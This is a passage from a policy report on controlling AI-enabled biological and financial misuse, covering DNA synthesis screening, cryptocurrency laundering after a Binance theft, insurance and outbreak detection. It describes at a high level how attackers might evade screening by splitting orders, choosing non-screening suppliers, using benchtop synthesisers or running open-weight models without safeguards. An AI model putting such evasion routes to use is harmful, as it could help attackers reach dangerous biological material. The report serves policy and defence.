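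Many of the flags will concern innocent virologists, as with AI companies' classifiers. NIST still has to standardise the reporting procedures, and it could spare many of these virologists trouble by letting sellers clear well-known laboratories quickly.

### AI-redesigned proteins

Software that looks for known sequences may miss a protein that AI has rewritten. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) tested this with AI-generated variants of known dangerous proteins. heise online's *Study* reports that the researchers ran more than 75,000 variants through four commercial screening systems. Not every system detected them reliably, and thousands got through.

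The researchers then worked with the software's makers on a patch. In a second trial, according to GlobalSpec, the patched systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier result, because the thousands of sequences that got through then came from the whole set of variants.

The missed variants were computer predictions, so the study doesn't show that the real proteins would have worked as weapons. IFP mentions later laboratory tests in which a few harmless proteins, redesigned in a similar way, did not reliably keep their function. The study also tested the software on individual proteins, not whole viruses, and left out the customer checks that a real order might face.

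*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a follow-up test of four recently patched tools on redesigned proteins split into smaller pieces. Two robustly detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, and upgrades improved the other two. These results are encouraging, but Sentinel's staff warn in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) that AI agents may make many current screening procedures inadequate without further patches.

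### The rules in late 2026

The White House issued its new screening policy on November 5, 2026. The 2024 framework had accepted sellers' word that they screened orders. Under the new policy, NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test the screening services. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. Anyone with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesis machines from companies on that list.

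*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), from the security nonprofit NTI, describes the penalties for violating the policy, which are much like those in the July policy on gain-of-function research. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The screening rules take full effect in October 2027.

| | Status | Whom it covers | Enforcement |
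|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Binding policy, in phases until October 2027 | Buyers with federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Loss of funding; fraud claims |
| European Union | Proposed law; adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Audits by member states; fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 | Suppliers and users | None |
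| New Zealand | Bill, stalled by March 2026 | Private companies too; a regulator would settle the details | None yet |

Most of the details about countries outside the United States come from Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. They attribute New Zealand's delay to a dispute over the bill's separate provisions on genetically modified organisms. Britain has since made mandatory screening a priority, according to IFP, but doesn't yet require any company to screen. China has no national screening rules, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined an industry consortium whose members screen orders.

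The American policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

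The policy could still influence companies abroad. American buyers account for 30% to 40% of synthetic DNA purchases worldwide, and Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign sellers want those customers. IFP spoke to a German company that had adopted better screening software for this reason. Rules for the whole American market would have a stronger effect than the current policy, under which a foreign company can screen only its federally funded customers.

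Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, aim to close this gap. NTI wants lawmakers to combine them into one law covering every supplier, reseller and machine maker, and to pass it early in the next Congress. A law would be harder for a future president to undo, but it would still need money, because NIST's duties under the policy depend on available funding. Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), doubts that the funding is certain.

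### How much of the market screens

An older NTI estimate gives the consortium's members about 80% of the world market. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening. Both can be true, because the members include the largest companies and some others may screen without advertising it. For an attacker, the number of companies matters more than their sales, because a single supplier with 0.1% of the market is enough if it will fill the order.

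IFP wants more than 80% of companies to screen by 2030, which is a much harder target than 80% of sales. It argues that screening can work even if some companies don't do it, as long as attackers can't tell which ones do. In an invented example, attackers choose suppliers at random, screening catches nine dangerous orders in ten, and half of the attackers who get caught give up or go to prison while the rest try again. If 20% of suppliers screen, about 90% of attackers eventually succeed. That falls to 71% at 50% coverage and 44% at 80%, so the second 30-point increase in coverage stops more attackers than the first. IFP's own model shows a similar pattern, with screening becoming much more useful once coverage passes 50% to 60%.

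Every attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen succeeds at any of these levels. IFP therefore opposes public lists of companies that screen, but the new American policy requires one. Although universities need to know where they may buy, attackers can treat a company's absence from the list as a clue that it doesn't screen. The best remedy is to make screening compulsory for every supplier.

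IFP reports that several tests, most of them unpublished, found that determined buyers could obtain hazardous sequences from DNA suppliers that screened orders badly or not at all. IFP also had a short fragment of the Ebola genome, which is far from a complete virus, delivered to a shared office. The seller asked no questions, though a careful one would have asked why an office wanted it.

### Ways around the check

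The official lists of known threats are short. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* counts 63 agents and toxins on the main American list, or about 150 items once export controls are included. A newly designed pathogen might match none of them, although CSIS considered designing one well beyond the AI of its time. An industry group has since sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk, and some developers are building software that predicts what a sequence does. NIST's single list should make screening more consistent, but every supplier could miss whatever NIST leaves out.

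Makers of biological design tools could help by marking the tools' output. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind prototype that puts a watermark in AI-generated proteins without impairing their function. Suppliers could then look more closely at orders with a watermark, but attackers could choose a tool that doesn't add one.

Suppliers also can't see one another's orders, so a buyer could split a purchase among several companies without any of them seeing anything alarming. Better methods of joining short pieces of DNA make this a bigger problem, and up to five times as many companies make short pieces as make gene-length DNA. Work on a shared clearing house has begun, but companies will be reluctant to reveal customers' unpublished research to competitors.

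Benchtop synthesisers let a laboratory make DNA without placing an order. The new policy requires new machines to reject any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out in 王's article that machines already in laboratories remain open to misuse. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins but doesn't require it. Few benchtop synthesisers are in use so far, but they will probably be able to make longer sequences in future, and AI could make them easier to use. RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026) tested eight AI agents on designing DNA and working with such a machine, and all eight designed biologically coherent segments in at least some attempts.

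Many attacks don't need synthetic DNA. The man arrested in Cologne in 2018 had made ricin, which comes from a plant, and the FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters worked in a laboratory that already held anthrax. Scientists can also alter an existing organism without ordering a new genome, so IFP considers live pathogens about as important to secure as DNA. Controlling these pathogens depends on the collections, hospitals and laboratories that hold them.

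### Contract and automated laboratories

Someone who can't do laboratory work may be able to pay a cloud laboratory or a contract research organisation (a company that runs experiments for other companies) to do it. Checking these laboratories' customers could therefore be more valuable than adding another filter on written advice.

Contract laboratories have more information than DNA sellers. They can see the planned experiment, the samples and often the results, so they might notice that a harmless-looking sequence is part of a worrying project. But drug companies often hide what they are testing from contractors to protect trade secrets, and a customer can divide a project among laboratories just as a buyer can divide a DNA order among sellers. Automation also removes the technician who might have questioned a strange request, so the laboratory would need software or a reviewer to check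 requests instead, though its machines can keep a complete record.

A contract laboratory can also weaken synthesis screening when it orders DNA for a client, because the seller may check the well-known laboratory and never learn who the client is. The practices described by Carter and colleagues address this by tracing the material to its final user. A laboratory that receives samples from the client and only runs experiments on them appears to have no duties under the November policy, which covers purchases of DNA and machines.

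Monrad and colleagues announced in November that Sentinel was starting a programme on contract and automated laboratories, along with live pathogens and plasmids (small rings of DNA). They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to design effective safeguards for the whole biological supply chain that place little burden on honest users. A sensible start would be to verify every customer and have an expert review the few projects that involve dangerous organisms or changes to how they spread. Routine work, such as testing blood samples, could go ahead with little delay.

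### Whether screening should come first

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists leaders of American DNA manufacturers among the signatories. Such a law would cost the AI companies almost nothing, so the manufacturers' support is better evidence that the burden is manageable. Large manufacturers may also benefit from the law, since smaller rivals will find it harder to afford compliance. Free screening software and cheap customer checks would reduce that disadvantage.

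IFP also cites British estimates that mandatory screening would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net benefit of £150 million a year. Most of that benefit comes from avoided pandemics, so the estimate depends on how likely such a pandemic is. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so the argument for screening rests on what AI and cheaper biology may soon make possible.

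Gronvall thinks screening is necessary but wants more spending on vaccines, hospital readiness and other preparations, which would also help in a natural pandemic. Her argument is strong on where to spend money but weaker on what to do first. Vaccines and hospitals need large budgets for many years, while Congress already has screening bills before it. The main cost of screening is modest, so passing a bill needn't take much from anything else.

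Universal screening should therefore be the first new law on biological misuse, but it shouldn't get most of the budget. Once every American supplier has to screen, the next funding should go to securing benchtop machines, live pathogens and contract laboratories. Securing the machines is especially urgent because laboratories keep equipment for years, and IFP expects building in controls now to be far easier than retrofitting thousands of machines later. In November, Sentinel still knew of nobody working on this full-time.

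## Financial controls: payments, sanctions and insurance

Someone who buys DNA, rents a laboratory or subscribes to an AI service usually leaves a payment record, and so does a criminal who collects a ransom. Banks and governments can use these records to identify attackers, block purchases or freeze stolen money. Insurers can act less directly, by charging careless companies more or refusing to cover them.

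### From a bank account to a frozen payment

Most countries base their money-laundering rules on the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body. When a customer opens an account, the bank checks the customer's identity or, if the customer is a company, finds out who really owns it. The bank also checks names against sanctions lists of those it may not deal with. It then uses software to monitor the account for payments that don't fit what it knows about the customer, such as large cash deposits from someone with no known income.

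Bank staff review the alerts. If a payment still looks suspicious, the bank sends a suspicious-activity report to the national financial intelligence unit, which can combine it with other banks' reports and pass the result to the police. Investigators can ask a court to freeze the money, while sanctions let a government freeze assets without first proving a crime. A freeze only stops the owner from moving the money, and the government usually needs a further legal process, called forfeiture, to take it permanently.

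Few alerts lead to follow-up by law enforcement. The Bank Policy Institute, an American trade group, surveyed 19 banks that had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed roughly 640,000 suspicious-activity reports in 2017. Among the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports. If that rate held for all 19, about one alert in 625 led to a follow-up. The banks employed some 14,000 people and spent $2.4 billion on this work. The trade group had an interest in making the system look wasteful, and police can search old reports without contacting the bank, so some of the other reports may have been useful. But Europol estimated in 2017 that European authorities investigated only about a tenth of the reports they received.

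The system also intrudes on many people's privacy. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, and they are not allowed to tell customers about them. This secrecy prevents customers from correcting mistakes, and it doesn't always protect their information. In 2020 journalists published an investigation based on more than 2,100 leaked reports.

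A bank may close an account it considers risky. British banks closed about 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, up from about 45,000 five years earlier, according to figures from the country's financial regulator. The figures don't show how many of these customers had done anything wrong. A bank risks a large fine if it keeps a criminal's account but usually loses little if it closes an innocent customer's account. That customer may then struggle to receive wages or pay rent.

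### Laundering, terrorism and proliferation

Money laundering hides the proceeds of crime, so the money is already illegal when the launderer receives it. Terrorist financing is defined by what the money will pay for, and the money may come from an ordinary salary. Proliferation financing pays for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, their means of delivery or related materials.

FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) uses that broad definition of proliferation financing, but FATF's standards cover only the risk that someone will breach or evade the UN Security Council's financial sanctions on weapons programmes. When FATF published the report, these were mainly sanctions on North Korea, though UN sanctions on Iran returned a few months later. A bank could therefore meet its duties on proliferation without looking for a private group that wants a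 biological weapon. Terrorist-financing rules could cover such a group, but only if the bank had some reason to suspect it.

Enforcement is weak in most countries. FATF rated only 16% of assessed countries as highly or substantially effective at applying UN sanctions on proliferation (45% of its own members and 10% of other countries). FATF's *Comprehensive Update on Terrorist Financing Risks* (2025) found that 69% of jurisdictions had serious weaknesses in investigating and prosecuting terrorist financing and securing convictions. A buyer who can choose where to bank can exploit these differences.

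### What attacks cost

Lone attackers rarely need much money. In the same report, FATF notes that self-funded individuals carried out the vast majority of recent ethnically or racially motivated terrorist attacks. Their spending often looked normal, and police found most of the useful financial evidence after the attacks. Unexplained cash deposits or a sudden change in how someone moves money sometimes expose an attacker, but these signs are also common among people who have changed jobs or are getting divorced.

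A biological attack could cost more than those attacks, but perhaps not enough to attract attention. In 2016 scientists in Canada used purchased DNA to recreate horsepox, a relative of smallpox that doesn't harm people. The DNA cost about $100,000 according to an NPR story carried by KPBS (2018), while Live Science's *People Could Make Smallpox from Scratch in a Lab, Scientists Warn* gives that figure for the whole six-month project. This would be a lot of money for most lone novices, but it would look normal in the accounts of a small biotechnology company. The scientists also had an established laboratory and years of training, which a novice could not buy for $100,000.

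Aum Shinrikyo, the group behind the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, had far more money than it needed. A University of Pittsburgh lecture cites an estimate that the group was worth about $1.5 billion in March 1995. Crime Library's *False Prophet*, a less authoritative source, puts the cost of its sarin factory at $10 million. If both figures are right, a government could have frozen 99% of Aum's wealth and still left it enough to build the factory. Yet the group failed in its attempts to make an effective biological weapon and to buy a nuclear one. It mainly lacked competence, which AI might supply.

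| Attacker | What payments may show | What financial controls can do |
|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Small purchases from wages or savings | Very little, unless police already suspect the person |
| Small trained group | Donations, shared accounts, equipment that doesn't fit its stated business | Block some outside funding and purchases |
| Criminal organisation | Ransoms and attempts to turn them into usable money | Take some of the profit, which weakens the motive |
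| State programme | Front companies, foreign suppliers, stolen cryptocurrency | Delay foreign purchases and make them more expensive |

Criminals who want money have to get it into a form they can spend, and each exchange or bank they use creates a chance to stop them. Controls on cashing out can therefore deter extortion, but not attacks by people who only want to kill.

State programmes have plenty of money but may need specialised equipment from abroad. They often buy it through intermediaries and companies with hidden owners. When a bank finances an international sale, it may see invoices and shipping papers, so it can ask why a small trading company wants a large fermenter. With an ordinary transfer, it usually sees only the amount and the two parties. A state avoids this check if it makes its own equipment or if no relevant sanctions cover it.

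### The Binance theft

Around October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group. According to TechRadar's *FBI seizes tools used by North Korean hackers*, the theft took about 20 minutes but followed months of preparation. The hackers got in through the device of an employee they had invited to a fake job interview.

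The US Secret Service and cryptocurrency companies froze the first funds within minutes. They could act so quickly partly because most cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a public ledger, or blockchain, so anyone can trace the money without knowing who holds it. Some issuers of stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency, can also freeze their coins wherever they are. Reiner (2026), in *FBI*, reports that two issuers, Tether and Circle, did so.

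| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| November 2 | About $3 billion frozen, according to blockchain security experts |
| November 12 | More than $2.7 billion frozen, according to the government, with court authority to seize or restrain over $1.2 billion of it |
| November 23 | More than $2.9 billion frozen, seized or returned; government files to forfeit over $1.1 billion |

The last row comes from the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). By then, the authorities and companies had stopped about 46% of the stolen money, nearly all of it in the first few days. This is an unusually large share. Europol estimated that EU countries froze or seized only about 2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014. Even so, the hackers or their partners still had around $3.4 billion.

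*FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) cites an estimate by the blockchain security firm Elliptic that the launderers had used about 12,000 wallets and 40,000 transactions across 11 blockchains, moving funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds. The FBI published a list of addresses for companies to block, but a wallet that passed a check could receive stolen money a few hours later. Several trading platforms said they were decentralised and couldn't block anyone. *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that ten days later the launderers were still moving money through mixers (services that obscure its source), exchanges and other channels.

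North Korea may have been paid before the funds were frozen. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly hands stolen funds to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. If it took a lump sum this time, later freezes cost the launderers money but didn't reduce North Korea's share. Even then, freezes should raise the launderers' fees for the next theft. But losing half the stolen money wouldn't necessarily halve North Korea's weapons programme, since it could spend the rest on its most important projects.

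AI may have played only a small part. Tom Robinson, a co-founder of Elliptic, thought the laundering was probably done by ordinary automation under human supervision, not by an AI agent. But Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation had found that the hackers hijacked an AI tool. The tool was Binance's own, and the security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that it was the only new element in the attack. If he is right, better filters on the hackers' own use of AI would have made little difference.

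### Gaps in the cryptocurrency rules

FATF's "Travel Rule" requires cryptocurrency companies to pass on the sender's and recipient's details with a transfer, as banks do. FATF (2026) reported in July that 91 of 109 jurisdictions had put the rule into law. But 55 of those 91 had taken no supervisory or enforcement action over it, so only a third of the 109 had both passed the rule and acted on it.

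The rule also doesn't reach transfers between two people who hold their cryptocurrency themselves, because no company is involved. Decentralised platforms are hard to regulate because authorities often can't find anyone who controls them. Only four jurisdictions required such platforms to get a licence or register, and only two had licensed or registered any.

Freezing stablecoins also depends on the issuer's cooperation. FATF describes a Cambodian financial group that laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, including at least $37 million stolen by North Korean hackers. After a stablecoin issuer froze more than $29 million linked to the group, the group launched its own stablecoin and advertised it as immune to freezing. Governments can still punish banks and exchanges that deal with such a business, which makes its coins harder to spend.

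AI could weaken these controls further. FATF's *Horizon Scan AI and Deepfakes* describes criminals who used stolen documents and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) to get past banks' identity checks. In another case, criminals used a fake video conference with senior executives to persuade a company's finance chief to transfer $25 million. FATF also expects that AI agents could run whole laundering operations and change their methods when a bank blocks them. Its 2026 update adds that open-weight models would let criminals plan how to move the money without facing AI companies' safeguards.

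The evidence that criminals use AI to create fake identities is much stronger than the evidence that AI agents launder money, which FATF presents mostly as scenarios. Banks can also use AI to detect crime. One bank asked a suspicious company for photographs of its premises, and the bank's software found that the background closely resembled a forged document from an earlier high-risk customer. However, a new detection tool can add to the millions of false alarms that banks already review.

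### Linking AI accounts and rented computers

Payment records can help identify who is behind an AI account. For example, an AI company might notice a user with a false name asking worrying questions about a pathogen. The user's bank might see that the same card paid for a rented server and an order from a laboratory supplier. Neither company would have strong evidence alone, but police with the right legal authority could combine the records.

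A bank and an AI company can't easily combine their records. American law protects banks that share suspicions about laundering or terrorism with one another, but the protection doesn't cover AI companies. A bank also can't tell an AI company that it has filed a suspicious-activity report. Even if they could share everything, the bank's records would show a payment to a DNA seller but not the sequence ordered. When criminals use a stolen access key, as in one of the cases Anthropic described, the payment record leads to the victim. Payment data is therefore more useful for investigating suspected misuse than for detecting it.

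Someone who runs an open-weight model on rented computers never has to deal with the AI company that made it. Checking the renter's identity could close part of this gap. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a know-your-customer scheme for customers who rent enough computing power to build a frontier model. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large AI model that could help with cyber attacks. It had not finalised the rule when the administration changed a year later.

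Such a threshold would catch developers but not most misusers, because running a model takes far less computing than training one. Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour to rent and performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws, would cost about $208 million. Twenty chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold the largest model Moonshot has released, and renting them would cost $1,440 a day, an amount many ordinary businesses spend.

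A better rule would require cloud companies and their resellers to verify the identity of anyone who rents enough hardware to run the largest open models, without inspecting what the customer does. This would preserve more privacy than monitoring, and it would give police a name if they later traced an attack to the server. Attackers could still use a smaller model, a foreign host or a stolen account, so the rule would do more to help investigators than to prevent attacks. That benefit would be too modest to justify imposing the rule on every small website owner.

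### Insurance as a price on risk

An insurer that may have to pay for a disaster has a reason to check its customers' safeguards. Companies often have to show that they keep backups and protect their logins before they can get cyber insurance. In theory, insurers could set similar conditions for AI companies and charge lower premiums to those with better safeguards.

Insurance premiums might not change behaviour much. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 billion for a catastrophe that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. The insurer's expected cost is $100,000 a year, so a safeguard that halves the risk saves only $50,000. If the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, the same safeguard prevents an expected $500 million of harm each year, 10,000 times the saving. Insurers also have no past claims to learn from, so they cannot reliably tell whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or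 1 in 100.

Insurers often refuse to cover the worst cases, because a single event could bring claims from thousands of customers at once. Many property policies exclude biological and nuclear contamination, and many insurers added exclusions for infectious disease after COVID-19. Since March 2023, the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required its cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

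These exclusions can also lead to years of argument. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion after NotPetya, a 2017 cyber attack that Western governments attributed to Russia's military. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024. A company hit by an AI-assisted attack could face a similar dispute over who was behind it or how much AI contributed.

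Governments can require insurance that the market would not otherwise provide. American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together, these provide about $16 billion. A similar scheme for AI developers would give each company a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety. The law professor Gabriel Weil instead proposes that courts award punitive damages in cases of smaller harm where the company also risked harm too large to insure. This would make companies pay for some of that risk before a catastrophe, but only if a smaller accident happened first and somebody sued.

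Mandatory insurance would work best for large developers with assets to lose. Even a small annual premium might exceed the budget of a university project that publishes a useful biological design tool. Like the state laws, the requirement would also miss foreign developers with no assets in the country.

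## Detection: finding an attempt or an attack

Finding a plot before an attack mostly requires combining clues that banks, AI companies, DNA suppliers and police hold separately. Once an attack has begun, people look for its effects in patients, sewage or computer networks.

### One plot, four weak signs

Suppose four people register a company and say it will develop cattle vaccines. Over several weeks, one of them asks a chatbot why their virus experiments keep failing, and a classifier flags two of the conversations. The company orders DNA that partly matches a dangerous pathogen, then cancels when the supplier asks for proof of safety approval. Its bank sees no sales, only cash deposits from one director. The local police have a complaint from that director's sister that he keeps saying most people deserve to die.

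Each sign has an innocent explanation. Veterinary scientists ask about failed experiments, customers give up on paperwork, new biotechnology companies have no sales, and families quarrel. Almost anyone who saw all four signs together would worry, but no one sees them all.

Suppose there are 100,000 small biology companies and one of them is planning an attack. Each sign has a 50% chance of appearing at that company and a 2% chance of appearing at any honest one, and the signs are independent.

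| Signs found at the same company | Honest companies expected to show them | Chance that a company showing them is the plotter |
|---|---|---|
| One particular sign | 2,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Two particular signs | 40 | 1 in 161 |
| Three particular signs | 0.8 | 14% |
| All four | 0.016 | 80% |

Real signs would work less well, because an honest company that studies cattle viruses could easily trigger both the classifier and the DNA check. The plotters also have only a 1 in 16 chance of showing all four signs, so an investigator who waited for all four would usually miss the plot. Finding the companies with several signs would also mean collecting the names of nearly 7,800 honest companies that showed at least one.

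Police can avoid most of that collection if they start from one good tip. If officers take the sister's tip seriously, they can seek one company's bank, DNA and chatbot records without collecting anyone else's.

### Who may tell whom

| Who has the sign | Whom they can tell (United States) | What holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Police, in an emergency; other AI companies, about methods of misuse | Users' privacy |
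| DNA supplier | The FBI | Customers' unpublished research |
| Bank | The financial intelligence unit; other banks, in some cases | A ban on revealing that it has filed a report |
| Police | Companies, through legal requests | The need for legal grounds; secrecy of investigations and intelligence |

American privacy law lets a communications company give police the content of messages if the company believes in good faith that an emergency threatens death or serious injury. Courts have not settled how far that law covers chatbots. A plan to grow a pathogen over many months also may not look like an emergency until near the end. If the police ask a company to search users' conversations, a court may treat the company as an agent of the government and require a warrant.

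Police can also demand records about a particular user. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for content, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. These are small numbers for a service with hundreds of millions of users, which suggests that investigators mostly ask about people they already suspect.

In 2015, Congress removed many of the obstacles to sharing information about cyber attacks. Mondaq's *Expiration of critical cyber information sharing law creates confusion* explains that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects companies from liability when they share information about threats and defences with the government or one another. The Act also gives them an antitrust exemption so that rivals can cooperate, and it includes privacy rules.

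But the act expired in 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. The Congressional Research Service describes one extension that ran to January 30, 2026. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that the latest runs only until December 11 and that banks and utilities want the protections to last until 2035. Senator Rand Paul, the chair of the committee in charge, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The expiry date was supposed to make Congress review the law's effects on privacy. CNAS (2026) argues that it has produced uncertainty instead of reform, which seems right, since a company can't build a sharing system around a protection that may lapse in a few weeks.

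Biology appears to have no equivalent. If an AI company and a DNA supplier shared information about the cattle vaccine company, the 2015 act would not protect them, because their purpose would not be cybersecurity. They could face claims for breach of confidence, and rival suppliers that agreed to refuse the same customer might also face an antitrust claim. A narrow law could protect reports to one government office and require that office to delete a name after a fixed period if it matches nothing else. This would be less intrusive than letting every company see every other company's suspicions.

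The reports would also need to describe behaviour. Edward You, a former FBI agent, worked on the 2010 American guidance for DNA suppliers. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), he writes that officials developed good ways to check what people were ordering but did much less to check their intent. He would now invite people who understand logistics and customer relationships. In the invented case, the cancelled order is probably a better clue than the sequence, and a salesperson is more likely to notice it than screening software.

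### When an AI company calls the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios involving gun violence. According to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026), about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. In February 2026, the same person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that killed eight people.

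Later that month, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to the Canadian government that reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" the company then required for a referral. OpenAI had since relaxed its criteria, so a referral no longer required a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria it would have reported the account. The company also discovered the attacker's second account only after the police named the attacker. It promised to improve its detection of banned users and set up a direct contact with Canadian police.

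OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026, about two a day, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo points out that the company gave no baseline. Outsiders can't judge whether 200 is too many or too few without knowing how many cases its staff reviewed and how many referrals led police to a real danger.

OpenAI reports far more child sexual abuse material, with 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, to the clearing house designated by US law. Reporting is routine because the law requires it and all reports go to one recipient. But such images are illegal in themselves, whereas discussion of violence can have many purposes. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that people discuss violence in fiction, history and politics, or because they are frightened or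 angry.

Referrals can have serious consequences for the user. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a second-degree felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas. A referral like this might prevent a killing. It might also teach people with disturbing thoughts to hide them, which would remove a chance to calm those people down or direct them to help.

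Even OpenAI's relaxed criteria for reporting violence concern imminent risk. This suits shootings better than biological plots, which could take a year or more. For weapons that could kill thousands, it would make more sense to report users who persistently seek prohibited help and show signs of real laboratory work, even if they have no date in mind.

### Finding an outbreak

If nobody finds the plot, the first warning of a biological attack may come from a doctor. The doctor sends a sample to a laboratory, which reports certain diseases to the health department, and officials there look for other cases. This can work quickly when the disease is rare and distinctive, as in 2001, when a doctor in Florida recognised anthrax in the first patient diagnosed after the letter attacks. It works much less well for a new virus that looks like flu, or for one that spreads for weeks before anyone feels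 ill. The delay includes the time it takes for symptoms to appear, for the patient to seek care and for the laboratory to test the sample.

Wastewater testing includes people who never see a doctor, because many infected people shed a pathogen's genetic material into the sewers. The usual method, PCR, copies a chosen genetic sequence until there is enough to measure. PCR is cheap and sensitive, but it detects only the sequences the laboratory chose to look for. It can also miss a known virus if a mutation changes the chosen sequence, and SecureBio's *Metagenomics* gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic.

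Metagenomic sequencing instead reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, and software works out which organisms they came from. It can find a virus nobody expected, but most of the fragments come from harmless microbes, so a laboratory has to read a very large number of them. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues' *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* estimates, using data from three American studies, that if 1% of people caught COVID-19 in a week, between 1 in 4 million and 1 in 2.6 billion fragments would come from the virus.

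The researchers estimated the yearly cost of weekly sequencing at one site, assuming that an alarm requires 100 fragments of the virus:

| Virus and method | Cost to detect it before 1% of people have had it | Cost to detect it before 0.01% have had it |
|---|---|---|
| Norovirus, reading everything | $52,000 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.9 million |
| COVID-19, reading everything | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
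| COVID-19, after enrichment | $69,000 to $101,000 | $69,000 to $287,000 |

The ranges are wide because sewers and laboratory methods differ. Norovirus is cheaper to find because it infects the gut. Enrichment uses molecular probes before sequencing to pull out fragments of chosen viruses, in this case about 40 respiratory ones. It greatly lowers the cost of finding viruses on the list but may make others harder to find. For norovirus, which was not on the list, the signal fell fivefold in one study and rose 25-fold in another. In *Testing wastewater for public health*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recommends using both untargeted sequencing for unexpected pathogens and targeted sequencing for known priorities.

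The largest public dataset of untargeted wastewater sequencing comes from CASPER, an American network that SecureBio helps run. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples from 27 sites in nine states, with about a billion pairs of fragments read from each sample. The sites cover 13 million people, roughly 4% of the US population. The results followed the rise and fall of COVID-19 and flu, which is good evidence that the network can track common viruses. An outbreak that starts elsewhere has to reach one of these sites before CASPER can detect it.

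In March 2026, the network gave its fastest warning so far, alerting a local health agency to measles seven days after the sample was collected. SecureBio (2026) hopes to cut this to five days and, with much more money, to three. CASPER has also found a single measles case in an area of more than a million people. But SecureBio acknowledges that it doesn't know how many cases the network missed, so this detection doesn't show that the network can usually find one patient in a million.

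Aircraft sewage could give an earlier warning of a virus from abroad. McLaren (2026), in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, explains that the sewage comes from long-distance travellers, who can spread a pathogen around the world quickly. But the amount of other microbial material hiding the virus can matter more than whose sewage is sampled.

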